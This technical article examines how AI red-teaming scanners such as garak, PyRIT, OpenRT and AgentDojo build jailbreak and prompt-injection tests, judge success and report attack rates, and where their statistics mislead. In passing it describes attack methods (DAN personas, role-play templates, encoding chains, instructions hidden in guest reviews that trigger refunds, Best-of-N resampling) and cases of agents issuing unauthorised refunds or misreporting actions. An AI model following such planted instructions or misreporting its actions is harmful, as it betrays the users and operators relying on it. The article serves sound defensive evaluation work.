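### Combining the parts at run time

Keeping goals and techniques separate saves a lot of writing. A contributor writes a new role-play once, and the tool inserts each goal, such as eliciting hate speech, product keys or discount codes, when the scan runs.

In garak's experimental system, the user picks a technique and one or more behaviours from the catalogue. Each behaviour comes with a short command, called a stub. The technique turns every stub into prompts, which keep the behaviour's code as a label. garak then looks up the detectors for that behaviour and applies them to the replies. The report includes a grid of techniques against behaviours, so a tester can see whether a role-play that failed to obtain hate speech did obtain product keys.

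A PyRIT user chooses a dataset, an attack, any converters, a target and a scorer, and can replace one without changing the rest. The wrapper that vsriramdas proposes puts all these choices in a settings file. To test a new version of the booking assistant, the hotel would change only the line that names the target.

A tool can also chain converters, for example by translating a prompt, encoding it and putting the result in an image. With 70 converters there are 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs of different ones, and many make no sense. The post gives the sequence Base64, Leetspeak, translation as an example of a chain. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, but Base64 uses both letters and digits to store information. A tool that applied the two in that order would scramble the message, and the target's failure to act on it would look like resistance.

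Other faulty combinations can pass for good results. If a user's selection leaves a garak technique with no behaviours to test, the probe sends nothing and the scan continues. OpenRT records an attack that crashes as unsuccessful. It logs the error, but the crash still lowers the attack success rate.

In OpenRT's results, most attack methods succeeded far more often against Llama 4 Scout than against GPT-5.2. Yet one method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 21.5% of requests with GPT-5.2 and on none with Scout. Scout may resist that method, or something may have gone wrong when the two were combined. The success rate doesn't show which, so a careful tester would read some of the replies.

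### Why 1,200 prompts may cover only 50 goals

Suppose a test suite has 50 goals, 8 techniques and 3 languages, and the tool tries every combination.

50 × 8 × 3 = 1,200 prompts

The library's maker can truthfully advertise 1,200 attacks, although the attacks cover only 50 distinct goals. If none of those goals involves issuing a refund, the library doesn't test whether an attacker can make the model issue one.

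Adding a fourth language raises the total by 400 prompts, to 1,600, without adding any goals. Adding a 51st goal instead raises it by only 24. A specialist may take a day to write that goal, while a program can produce the extra translations in minutes, so a toolmaker who wants a bigger total has good reason to choose the translations.

Templates inflate the count in the same way. garak's grandmother role-play combines different relatives, actions and activities, so five relatives, three actions and four activities would give 60 prompts for one goal, all variations on the same story. That is twice garak's suggested minimum for a whole probe, though the guidance also recommends good variation.

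The extra prompts have some value, because a model may refuse a request in English but comply in Portuguese, which only a test in Portuguese will reveal. But the 24 prompts for each goal are related. A model that has learned to refuse everything about explosives will probably refuse most of the prompts for an explosives goal, so 24 refusals for one goal are much weaker evidence than refusals of 24 unrelated requests.

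Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per goal, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same goal, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. With m = 24 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.3 = 7.9. The 1,200 prompts then measure the average success rate about as precisely as 1,200 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 152 independent prompts would. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 50 independent prompts. The actual correlation varies with the target and suite, but a tester can estimate it from the results.

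OpenRT's published tests have the same structure on a larger scale. The standard HarmBench set contains 200 requests, so the 35 black-box methods produce 7,000 attacks on each model that accepts images. (Wang and colleagues write that they evaluated all 37 methods, but their results leave out the two that need white-box access.) These attacks provide a lot of evidence about how persistence and technique affect a model's answers to those 200 requests, but they don't show how it would respond to a kind of request that HarmBench omits.

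A library's maker could avoid the confusion by reporting the number of goals, techniques and languages separately. Naming the technique families would also help, since eight techniques could all be role-plays.

### What a test of an agent needs

A prompt and an evaluator are enough to test whether a chatbot will write something it shouldn't. An agent test also needs an environment with working tools, a legitimate task, a place where hostile text can enter, and a check on what the agent did.

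Suppose the hotel's manager asks the booking assistant to summarise this week's guest reviews, and an attacker has posted a review containing an instruction to refund a booking. To test this, somebody has to build a review page and a payment system, real or simulated, and let the assistant use both. The tester then checks the payment records for the refund, because the assistant may have issued it without telling the manager, or claimed to issue it without calling the payment tool.

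AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a bank, a travel agency, a workplace chat service, and an office with email and a calendar. Together, these environments give the agent 74 tools. Each environment has its own data, such as messages and account balances, which change when the agent uses a tool. Some of the data has gaps where the test can insert hostile text.

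AgentDojo contains two kinds of task. A user task is what the agent ought to do, such as paying a bill, and an injection task is what the attacker wants it to do, such as sending money elsewhere. Each task has its own check, a short program that inspects the final state of the environment and, where necessary, the agent's answer. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model to judge the results because hostile text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

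To start a run, the test puts an injection into the data and gives the agent a user task. The agent calls tools, and one of the results contains the injection. When the agent stops, one program checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are needed because an agent that refuses to open any email will never obey an instruction hidden in one, but it is useless as an email assistant.

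AgentDojo also combines its parts by multiplication. The original version pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Workplace chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 security cases therefore contain only 27 attacker goals. Pairing each goal with different tasks tests more than repeating it would, because an agent may ignore a hostile instruction during one task and follow it during another.

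General-purpose engines can carry out parts of such a test. In PyRIT, a target can be a storage account as well as a model. The tool can leave a document containing hostile text in the account, then target an assistant that reads from it. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also describe targets that send an email or add text to a website. PyRIT can therefore deliver an indirect injection, but the user has to supply the assistant and its legitimate task.

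The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. One test the Alliance suggests temporarily gives an agent a role with more permissions and checks whether it tries to keep them. In PyRIT, that role is only a description in a prompt. If the model says it has opened a restricted database, the tester learns only that the model was willing to make that claim. To find out whether real access controls would have stopped it, the tester has to connect a real system and inspect its logs.

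garak's agent probe examines each of the agent's tools and makes up to five attempts against it by default. Users have to switch it on, because it isn't part of a normal scan. According to garak's reference pages, a judge model then reads the agent's response, along with the attack and details of the tool, and decides whether the attack succeeded. This is much easier to set up than AgentDojo, since nobody has to write a separate check for each task. However, the judge may miss a refund that the agent's response doesn't mention.

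Environments take so much work to build that researchers have tried to make attacks portable between them. DoomArena, which a team led by ServiceNow researchers released in 2025, keeps the attack separate from the environment so that the same attack can run in more than one. It connects to simulations that others have built, including one for web browsing and one for customer service. The tester specifies which parts the attacker controls, such as a web page or the customer's messages, and DoomArena inserts the attack there.

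Someone who moves an attack library to a new kind of agent can usually keep the techniques, but has to rewrite many of the goals and nearly all of the checks. A technique such as disguising an instruction as a system notice can work in a guest review, a calendar entry or a bank statement. A goal such as issuing a refund makes sense only if the agent has a tool for refunds, and the check has to look for refunds where they appear in the records.

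## How does a tool decide that an attack succeeded, and how often is it wrong?

If an attack tries to trigger a refund, the payment record shows whether it worked. Most tests leave no such record, so an evaluator has to judge success from the target's reply alone. Researchers who compared evaluators' judgments with those of human readers found many mistakes, though the number depended heavily on which replies they checked.

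Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the criterion that testers care about, such as whether a reply breaks company policy, from the judge that stands in for it. An expert could apply the criterion, but hiring one to read thousands of replies after every software update would cost too much. The criterion itself can also be useless, as in their example of calling a reply unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that rule perfectly, but the score would not measure safety.

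### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluators search the reply for certain strings. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) classed 82% of garak's built-in evaluators as rule-based, meaning that they use string matching or similar fixed rules. Some rules check for signs of success. For example, one well-known attack asks the model to play a persona called DAN, and garak searches the reply for "DAN:" and a couple of similar markers. Other rules check whether a refusal is missing. One garak detector counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list taken from ChatGPT's refusals.

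Suppose a tester asks the children's quiz program, which mustn't give away answers, for the capital of Australia. If it replies "Nice try, have another guess!", it has refused, but this kind of detector would record a successful attack because the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. If "I can't" were on the list, the detector would record "I can't believe you don't know, it's Canberra!" as a refusal, even though it gives away the answer. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword detector recognises only one known problem and doesn't generalise to new ones.

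For this reason they also gave garak some *trained classifiers*, which learn from labelled examples to recognise things like abusive text. A classifier can spot an insult that isn't on any list, but it works best on text that resembles its examples. If a guest asks the booking assistant for a rude poem about the manager, the assistant might answer, "I'd rather not call Mr Hall a pompous windbag." A classifier trained to find insults may flag this refusal because it contains one. The classifier may also miss an insult in Portuguese if all its examples were in English.

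A language-model judge reads the reply with instructions about what counts as success, and usually sees the attack too. It can therefore recognise that the assistant was declining to insult Mr Hall. But a judge can misapply its instructions. If the quiz program gives two answers, "I can't tell you" followed by "Canberra", a judge may label the whole reply a refusal because part of it is one. Brokman and colleagues found this mistake in PyRIT, even though the judge's explanation stated that the second answer had supplied the information. Tone can also mislead a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

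### Four scanners in late 2024

Brokman and colleagues say they were the first to measure how badly scanners misjudge attacks. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. CyberSecEval is a suite from Meta that mainly checks whether models write insecure or malicious code. Just over half of the tools' roughly 5,000 prompts were garak prompts that test for biased or abusive continuations. The researchers labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand, compared their labels with those from the tools' evaluators, and gave each success rate a margin of error.

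The figures are now historical, since they describe versions from the second half of 2024. These are the results for jailbreaks on GPT-4o, with each tool's largest margin for any attack category and target:

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Success rate on GPT-4o | Margin of error | Largest margin in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8 points | 26.4 points |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1 points | 15.6 points |
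| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9 points | 22.7 points |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3 points | 19.8 points |

garak's 26.4 points came from its continuation prompts on Command R. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The success rate that garak reported there was only 23%, and subtracting the margin would give a negative number. The margin is therefore better understood as a rough measure of unreliability than as a range containing the true rate.

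They conclude that the tools with language-model judges, PyRIT and Giskard, were the most reliable, with PyRIT first. Some of the margins behind that ranking look wrong. Nine of the 40 are 0.2% or less, including two for a PyRIT test with only 20 prompts, and may be decimals printed as percentages. As printed, PyRIT's margins average about 8 points and Giskard's about 9. If those nine are decimals, so that 0.2% should be 20%, the averages become about 12 and 11, and Giskard comes first. Both tools still have lower averages than garak and CyberSecEval.

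garak's jailbreak success rate in the table is seven times Giskard's, but each tool used its own evaluator on replies to its own prompts, so the difference could come from stronger attacks, a more lenient definition of success, or both. garak could count a jailbreak as successful merely because the target had adopted the persona. Giskard judged many replies against a list of requirements, some of which a model had written for that test. To separate the effect of the attacks from that of the evaluators, the researchers would have had to run all four evaluators on all four sets of replies, but they published only four of those 16 combinations.

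Judging by the hand labels, garak's attacks probably did work more often than Giskard's. Even if garak's rate was too high by its full margin and Giskard's too low by its own, the rates would still be about 38% and 11%. But if the researchers spread their labels evenly, each of the 40 success rates had only about 25 labelled replies, too few to measure the gap.

The published mistakes show that small details can cause a wrong verdict. One target began its reply "ANTI-DAN here!", and garak missed the adopted persona because its rule required a colon after the name. The rule in garak's current documentation still requires the colon. A Giskard rule counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the target had offered to write unethical content. Giskard's judge also made the opposite error, failing a good refusal because it didn't include a way for users to make reports. The model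 that wrote the judge's requirements had added that one.

### garak grades its own detectors

garak's maintainers now test many of its detectors on labelled replies, so users no longer have to rely on a 2024 paper to learn how good the detectors are. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls a reply a hit if it shows the failure the detector looks for, and a pass if it doesn't.

Suppose the testers have 100 hits and 200 passes, and a detector flags 63 of the hits and 10 of the passes. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real hits:

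precision = 63 ÷ (63 + 10) ≈ 0.86

Recall is the share of real hits that the detector flags:

recall = 63 ÷ 100 = 0.63

F1 combines them in a way that penalises a detector for being poor at either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

garak ranks its detectors by F1. It calls a score above 0.8 excellent, one above 0.6 good, and one of 0.2 or less critical, so this detector would count as good.

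That grade depends on the mix of hits and passes in the test. Suppose a well-defended target gives 1,000 replies, only 20 of which are real hits. The same detector, with the same chance of error on each kind of reply, would flag about 13 of the hits and 49 of the 980 passes. Its precision would drop to 20%, meaning that about four in five of the attacks reported as successful would be false alarms. Its F1 would drop to about 0.31, which is poor on garak's scale.

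For detectors with at least 50 labelled replies, garak also uses a method called the bootstrap to give a 95% confidence interval for F1. In the example, a program would draw 100 replies at random from the 100 hits, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would draw 200 from the passes in the same way and calculate F1 for the 300 drawn replies. After 10,000 rounds, it would discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores, and the interval would run from the lowest remaining score to the highest.

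The interval shows how much F1 might vary with a different sample of similar replies. It doesn't account for wrong labels, and some of garak's labels come from an ensemble of language models instead of people. It also doesn't account for the chance that a user's target writes quite differently from the models in the test. A string detector may score low just because many real hits lack the string it was designed to find.

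The maintainers keep the current values in detector_metrics_summary.json, in the data/detectors-eval folder of garak's code. The documentation shows an example of this file with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.90, but those figures only illustrate the format and are not results. Some detectors have no entry because nobody has evaluated them yet.

### How reliable are language-model judges?

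Erez and colleagues, from the same Fujitsu laboratory as Brokman, ran the kind of comparison that was missing in 2024, changing only the evaluator. They sent prompts from 25 categories in garak 0.13.2 to Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini and collected about 23,000 replies. Both garak's default detectors and a judge based on Grok-4.1 then labelled the same replies.

The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories. For misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%. For continuation prompts, which were part of the group with the 37% error rate in 2024, they disagreed on 1.3%. The detectors for those prompts may have improved, or both evaluators may make the same mistakes.

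Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the replies in the 22 categories to find out which evaluator was right. garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and the Grok judge agreed with it 89% of the time. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but the figures measure agreement with another language model. Grok and GPT-5.2 worked from general instructions about what counts as a successful attack, while garak's detectors have their own rules, so some of Grok's higher agreement may come from sharing a definition with GPT-5.2.

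The results for misleading claims support this suspicion. garak's detector agreed with GPT-5.2 on just 2% of the replies in that category. Random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so the detector and the verifier were probably using different criteria.

To check the verifier, GPT-5.2, Erez labelled 200 replies himself and agreed with it on 93%. This supports the overall ranking but is weak evidence for any one category, since the sample averages only eight replies for each of the 25 categories. The verifier also slightly overcounted successes. It marked ten replies as successes that Erez did not, and missed four that he did.

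garak's own detectors agreed with the verifier more often than the Grok judge did in four categories, including one that checks whether the target repeats a known test signature and one that checks for leaked text. In those cases success largely *is* the appearance of particular characters, so a string search suits the task. Replacing 17 of the detectors with the judge gave slightly better agreement than replacing all of them (89.9% against 89.3%). Taking a majority vote among three judges didn't beat Grok alone. Using the judge everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15.

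*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It tested four judges fine-tuned to recognise harmful replies, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, against human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models, covering five methods of attack. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests and on 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

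Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. The researchers checked this using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama's replies, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These error rates leave out most of the easy cases, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. If 90% of a target's replies are plain refusals that a judge always labels correctly, and the judge gets 55% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the judge would be close to guessing on the replies that look harmful, which determine the success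 rate.

The paper also contradicts itself on how often StrongREJECT was right. It counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%. Elsewhere it reports that the number of replies falls as the human harm rating rises, which suggests that only 22% were harmful.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One method in the study, Best-of-N, varies a prompt at random up to 10,000 times and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless replies, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

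1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a tool wrongly counts 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 failed attempts, and one is almost certain in 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

Other studies report closer agreement with people, though sometimes only in the totals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human readers labeled 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, GPT-4o and the readers could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 replies. The same study compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3,150 replies in ten languages and described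 the difference in unsafe labels, 1.93% of all replies, as minor. But Claude labeled 478 replies unsafe and GPT-4o 417, so Claude's count was about 15% higher. For Korean, Claude labeled 49 replies unsafe and GPT-4o 34.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, found that the LlamaGuard judge flagged many harmless replies. A GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often overall. Two newer judges produced attack success rates about 30% apart on both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

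### Correcting for a known error rate

Testers who know how often an evaluator errs can correct the success rate it produces. They need its sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it flags (the same thing as recall), and its specificity, the share of real failures it leaves unflagged. Let p be the true success rate and q the observed one. The evaluator flags some of the real successes and also, by mistake, some of the failures, so

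q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The detector in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.95, since it left 190 of the 200 passes unflagged. Brokman's worst case would have the same sensitivity if the 37% error rate was the share of successful attacks that garak missed. If the tool reports a success rate of 20%, then

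p = (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.26

Out of 1,000 attempts, about 259 really succeeded. The detector flagged 163 of those and missed 96. It also wrongly flagged 37 of the 741 failures, so the report shows 200 successes.

The corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If sensitivity is measured as 0.63 from 100 labelled hits, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.72, which would put the corrected success rate anywhere from 31% down to 22%. If the observed rate were 3%, the formula would give a negative result, because at a specificity of 0.95 false alarms alone should produce a rate of 5%. A negative result would mean that the specificity was wrong for this target or that chance had affected the observed rate.

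The correction is nearly useless for a judge that is close to guessing. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the formula's denominator is 0.10, so a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 30-point error in the corrected rate. If both are 0.50, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. In the example above, precision is 163 ÷ 200, or 81.5%, so the observed 20% would become 16.3%, further from the true 26%. The method removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, which the researchers couldn't estimate because they labelled only flagged replies. Their corrected rates may therefore be too low, especially if the judge misses many successes.

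garak allows for detector errors in the confidence intervals it puts around success rates, but only if it has the detector's sensitivity and specificity. According to garak's *Reporting*, it otherwise assumes that the detector is perfect. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that the run had many replies.

### When the error rate depends on the target

The correction also fails if testers measure an evaluator's errors on one target and apply them to another. Suppose the hotel chain is choosing between two models, A and B, and a scan gives both a success rate of 20%. The evaluator looks for refusal phrases taken from ChatGPT. Model A refuses in similar words, so the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.95, and A's true rate is 26%. Model B refuses in its own chatty style, and the evaluator mistakes more of its refusals for successes. With the same sensitivity but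 a specificity of 0.85, B's true rate is

(0.20 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.10

B is much safer, but if the hotel used A's error rates for both models, it would get 26% for both.

If the evaluator is better than guessing, applying the same correction to every target doesn't change their order, because a higher observed success rate always produces a higher corrected rate. The correction therefore can't fix the ranking of two models that the evaluator's errors have put in the wrong order.

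The HarmBench classifier's 45% and 58% are direct evidence that error rates vary between targets. Brokman and colleagues' margins for garak's continuation prompts also varied, from 13.2 points on GPT-4o to 26.4 on Command R. Erez and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They put an uncertainty range around each success rate, found the same widths for all three targets, and suggest that testers could reuse those widths in future scans. However, they based each width on how often the judge agreed with GPT-5.2 in that attack category. If they pooled the three targets to calculate that rate, the widths would match even if the judge's errors varied between models.

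Error rates also vary by type of attack, even on a single target, so a correction based on the overall error rate can become inaccurate when the mix of prompts changes. In Erez and colleagues' tests, garak's detectors agreed with the verifier on 21% of replies to requests for malware and 88% of replies to attempts to extract training text. If the hotel's next scan contained a larger share of malware prompts, the detectors' overall error rate would rise even if the detectors and the booking assistant stayed the same.

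## What does a scan score mean, and when can two scores be compared?

Two teams can test the same booking assistant with the same attacks, use an evaluator that makes no mistakes, and still report very different scores. One team may allow ten attempts while the other allows one, try the techniques in a different order, or average the results differently.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack gets the discount code out of the assistant 5% of the time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

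1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50. The relevant figure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who plants an instruction in a guest review may get only one, when the assistant reads that page, but someone typing into the chat box can try many times.

Researchers sometimes compare a success rate based on many attempts per goal with one based on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper reported that this attack succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 31%. But for Generation Exploitation,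 the researchers collected 392 replies per goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while for Greedy Coordinate Gradient they used a single reply. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies per goal under each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of goals with at least one success rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. At higher temperatures, many goals became harder to achieve, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 replies.

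Repeating a request is a serious attack in itself, so a fair test of a clever jailbreak has to check whether it does better than repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. In the study that published those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

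Some of that 83% may not be real harm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. A search for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, a trained classifier counted 80% and a judge model 50%. One author read the replies and put the share at about 42%, by an admittedly subjective standard. Some replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a very high temperature probably produces more of those. Even so, all three evaluators had recorded a success rate of zero when the model answered each request only once.

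### Attempts that aren't independent

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard and that attempts are independent. If some goals are harder than others, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates how many goals repeated attempts will achieve. Suppose the attack works 10% of the time for half the goals and never for the rest. The average is still 5%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will achieve 40% of the goals. The actual figure is 33%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

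Real test results fall short of the formula in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for two later models. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes CAISI's attempts to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

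| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |

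The last row is the simplest to explain. Attacks succeeded far more often than the 57% average on some of CAISI's five tasks and far less often on others, so the average described none of them well. The tasks also ranged in harm from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of values. They assume that the chances of success for different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of goals that still resist after N attempts is then roughly

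1 − ASR after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many goals have a tiny chance of success, so additional attempts help slowly. If α is 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the number of goals that still resist. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* has a similar account of why success rates follow this kind of curve. That 2025 paper shows that the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but that the average shrinks much more slowly because a few very hard problems dominate it.

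A tester can use the curve to estimate results that would cost too much to measure. With Opus 4.5, 66.4% of attacks still failed after ten attempts and 37% after 100, which implies an α of about 0.25. If the curve continued, about 21% would still fail after 1,000 attempts, so the success rate would be 79%. Two points are a thin basis for that estimate. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per goal, predicted the success rate after 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.)

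No finite set of goals can follow such a curve forever. Once the number of attempts is well above 1 divided by the success chance of the hardest goal, attacks soon achieve the last few goals. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) calls this limit the dataset's "resolution budget" and uses the slope of the curve at each point, which can change as attempts accumulate. It also counts rewordings of a prompt separately from repeated replies to the same wording, since ten rewordings may not have the same effect as ten replies.

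One attack method can do worse than another on the first attempt but better after several, because success rates rise at different speeds as attempts are added. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that making small random changes to a prompt worked less often than another method, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on an older model, Vicuna. A method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of goals, against 32% for DeepInception, which uses a nested science-fiction story. When they allowed both methods up to five replies per goal, the rewriting method dropped to 16% and DeepInception, which had previously had only one reply, rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on replies may not account for the whole change, and they didn't repeat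 the experiment. They recommend plotting success against the number of attempts instead of reporting one point.

Attempts can also influence each other directly. If the target has no randomness in its word choice, the tester learns little more from sending the same prompt ten times than from sending it once. A service that suspends an account after three suspicious messages makes later attempts useless. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance each time, and may do better than the formula predicts.

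### One strategy after another

Red Hat's garak-based assessment tries its attack strategies in a fixed order. It sends every prompt unchanged, then adds hostile system prompts, then varies the wording statistically, then translates the prompts into Chinese. Finally, an attacker model writes new prompts based on the target's replies. The assessment tries each strategy only on the prompts for which all the earlier ones failed. The reported attack success rate is the share of the original prompts for which at least one strategy succeeded.

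Suppose strategy A breaks 40 of 100 prompts, and strategy B then breaks 15 of the remaining 60.

Total: (40 + 15) ÷ 100 = 55%

B alone: 15 ÷ 60 = 25%

A is not necessarily the stronger attack, despite its 40% rate, because it ran on all 100 prompts, including the easy ones, while B ran only on those that A had failed to break. If B had gone first, it would have broken the same 15 plus anywhere from none to all of the 40 that A broke, so its rate could have been anything from 15% to 55%. If B had broken 50, A would have broken five of the remaining 50, and the report would have shown A at 10%. The total would still have been 55%, apart from some variation due to randomness in the replies.

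The same problem affects comparisons between targets. If A breaks only 10 of 100 prompts on a second model and B then breaks 27 of the remaining 90, B's rate is 30%, which makes the second model look weaker against B than the first. But B ran on many prompts on the second model that A had already removed on the first. Only the totals, 55% for the first model and 37% for the second, are worth comparing.

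B's 15 successes may not all be due to B either. B retried those 60 prompts, and if 10% of them would have succeeded when resent unchanged, six of the 15 successes needed no new strategy. To find out, the tester would have to resend those prompts unchanged as many times as B tried them.

Running the strategies in this order saves money because the attacker model isn't used on prompts that the tested model already fails without it. It also makes the total depend on which strategies ran. Red Hat's instructions allow customers without internet access to skip translation, and skipping it can only lower the total or leave it the same. Two customers could therefore test the same model with the same product and get different rates.

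Server errors also count in the target's favour. If the model's server returns an error code, Red Hat's assessment marks the prompt as rejected without running the judge. This makes sense if the error means a guardrail blocked the prompt. But if the server was overloaded, the model still gets credit for resisting an attack it never processed.

### garak's Z-score

A pass rate doesn't show whether a result is unusual, because some garak probes are much harder to resist than others. garak therefore also compares the target with a reference group of other models, as garak's *Calibration* explains. For each pair of probe and detector, it calculates

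Z = (target's pass rate − group's mean pass rate) ÷ group's standard deviation

The pass rate is 1 minus the attack success rate, and the standard deviation measures how widely the group's pass rates vary. A Z-score of +1 means the target's pass rate is one standard deviation above the group's average. In garak, any higher score counts as "much better than average".

The maintainers want the group to be large enough for useful statistics but small enough to test affordably. They choose recent models in three size bands, from 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to more than 100 billion, with at most two from any provider. They prefer models with published weights because those are the easiest to test. They try not to replace the group often, because doing so makes old and new results hard to compare.

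Suppose the group's mean pass rate on a role-play probe is 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the booking assistant passes 45% of the time. The attack succeeded in 55% of attempts, but the assistant's Z-score is +1.5, well into "much better than average", because most other models did worse. Conversely, if the group averages 97% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a target that passes 93% of the time gets a Z-score of −2, even though it resisted most attempts.

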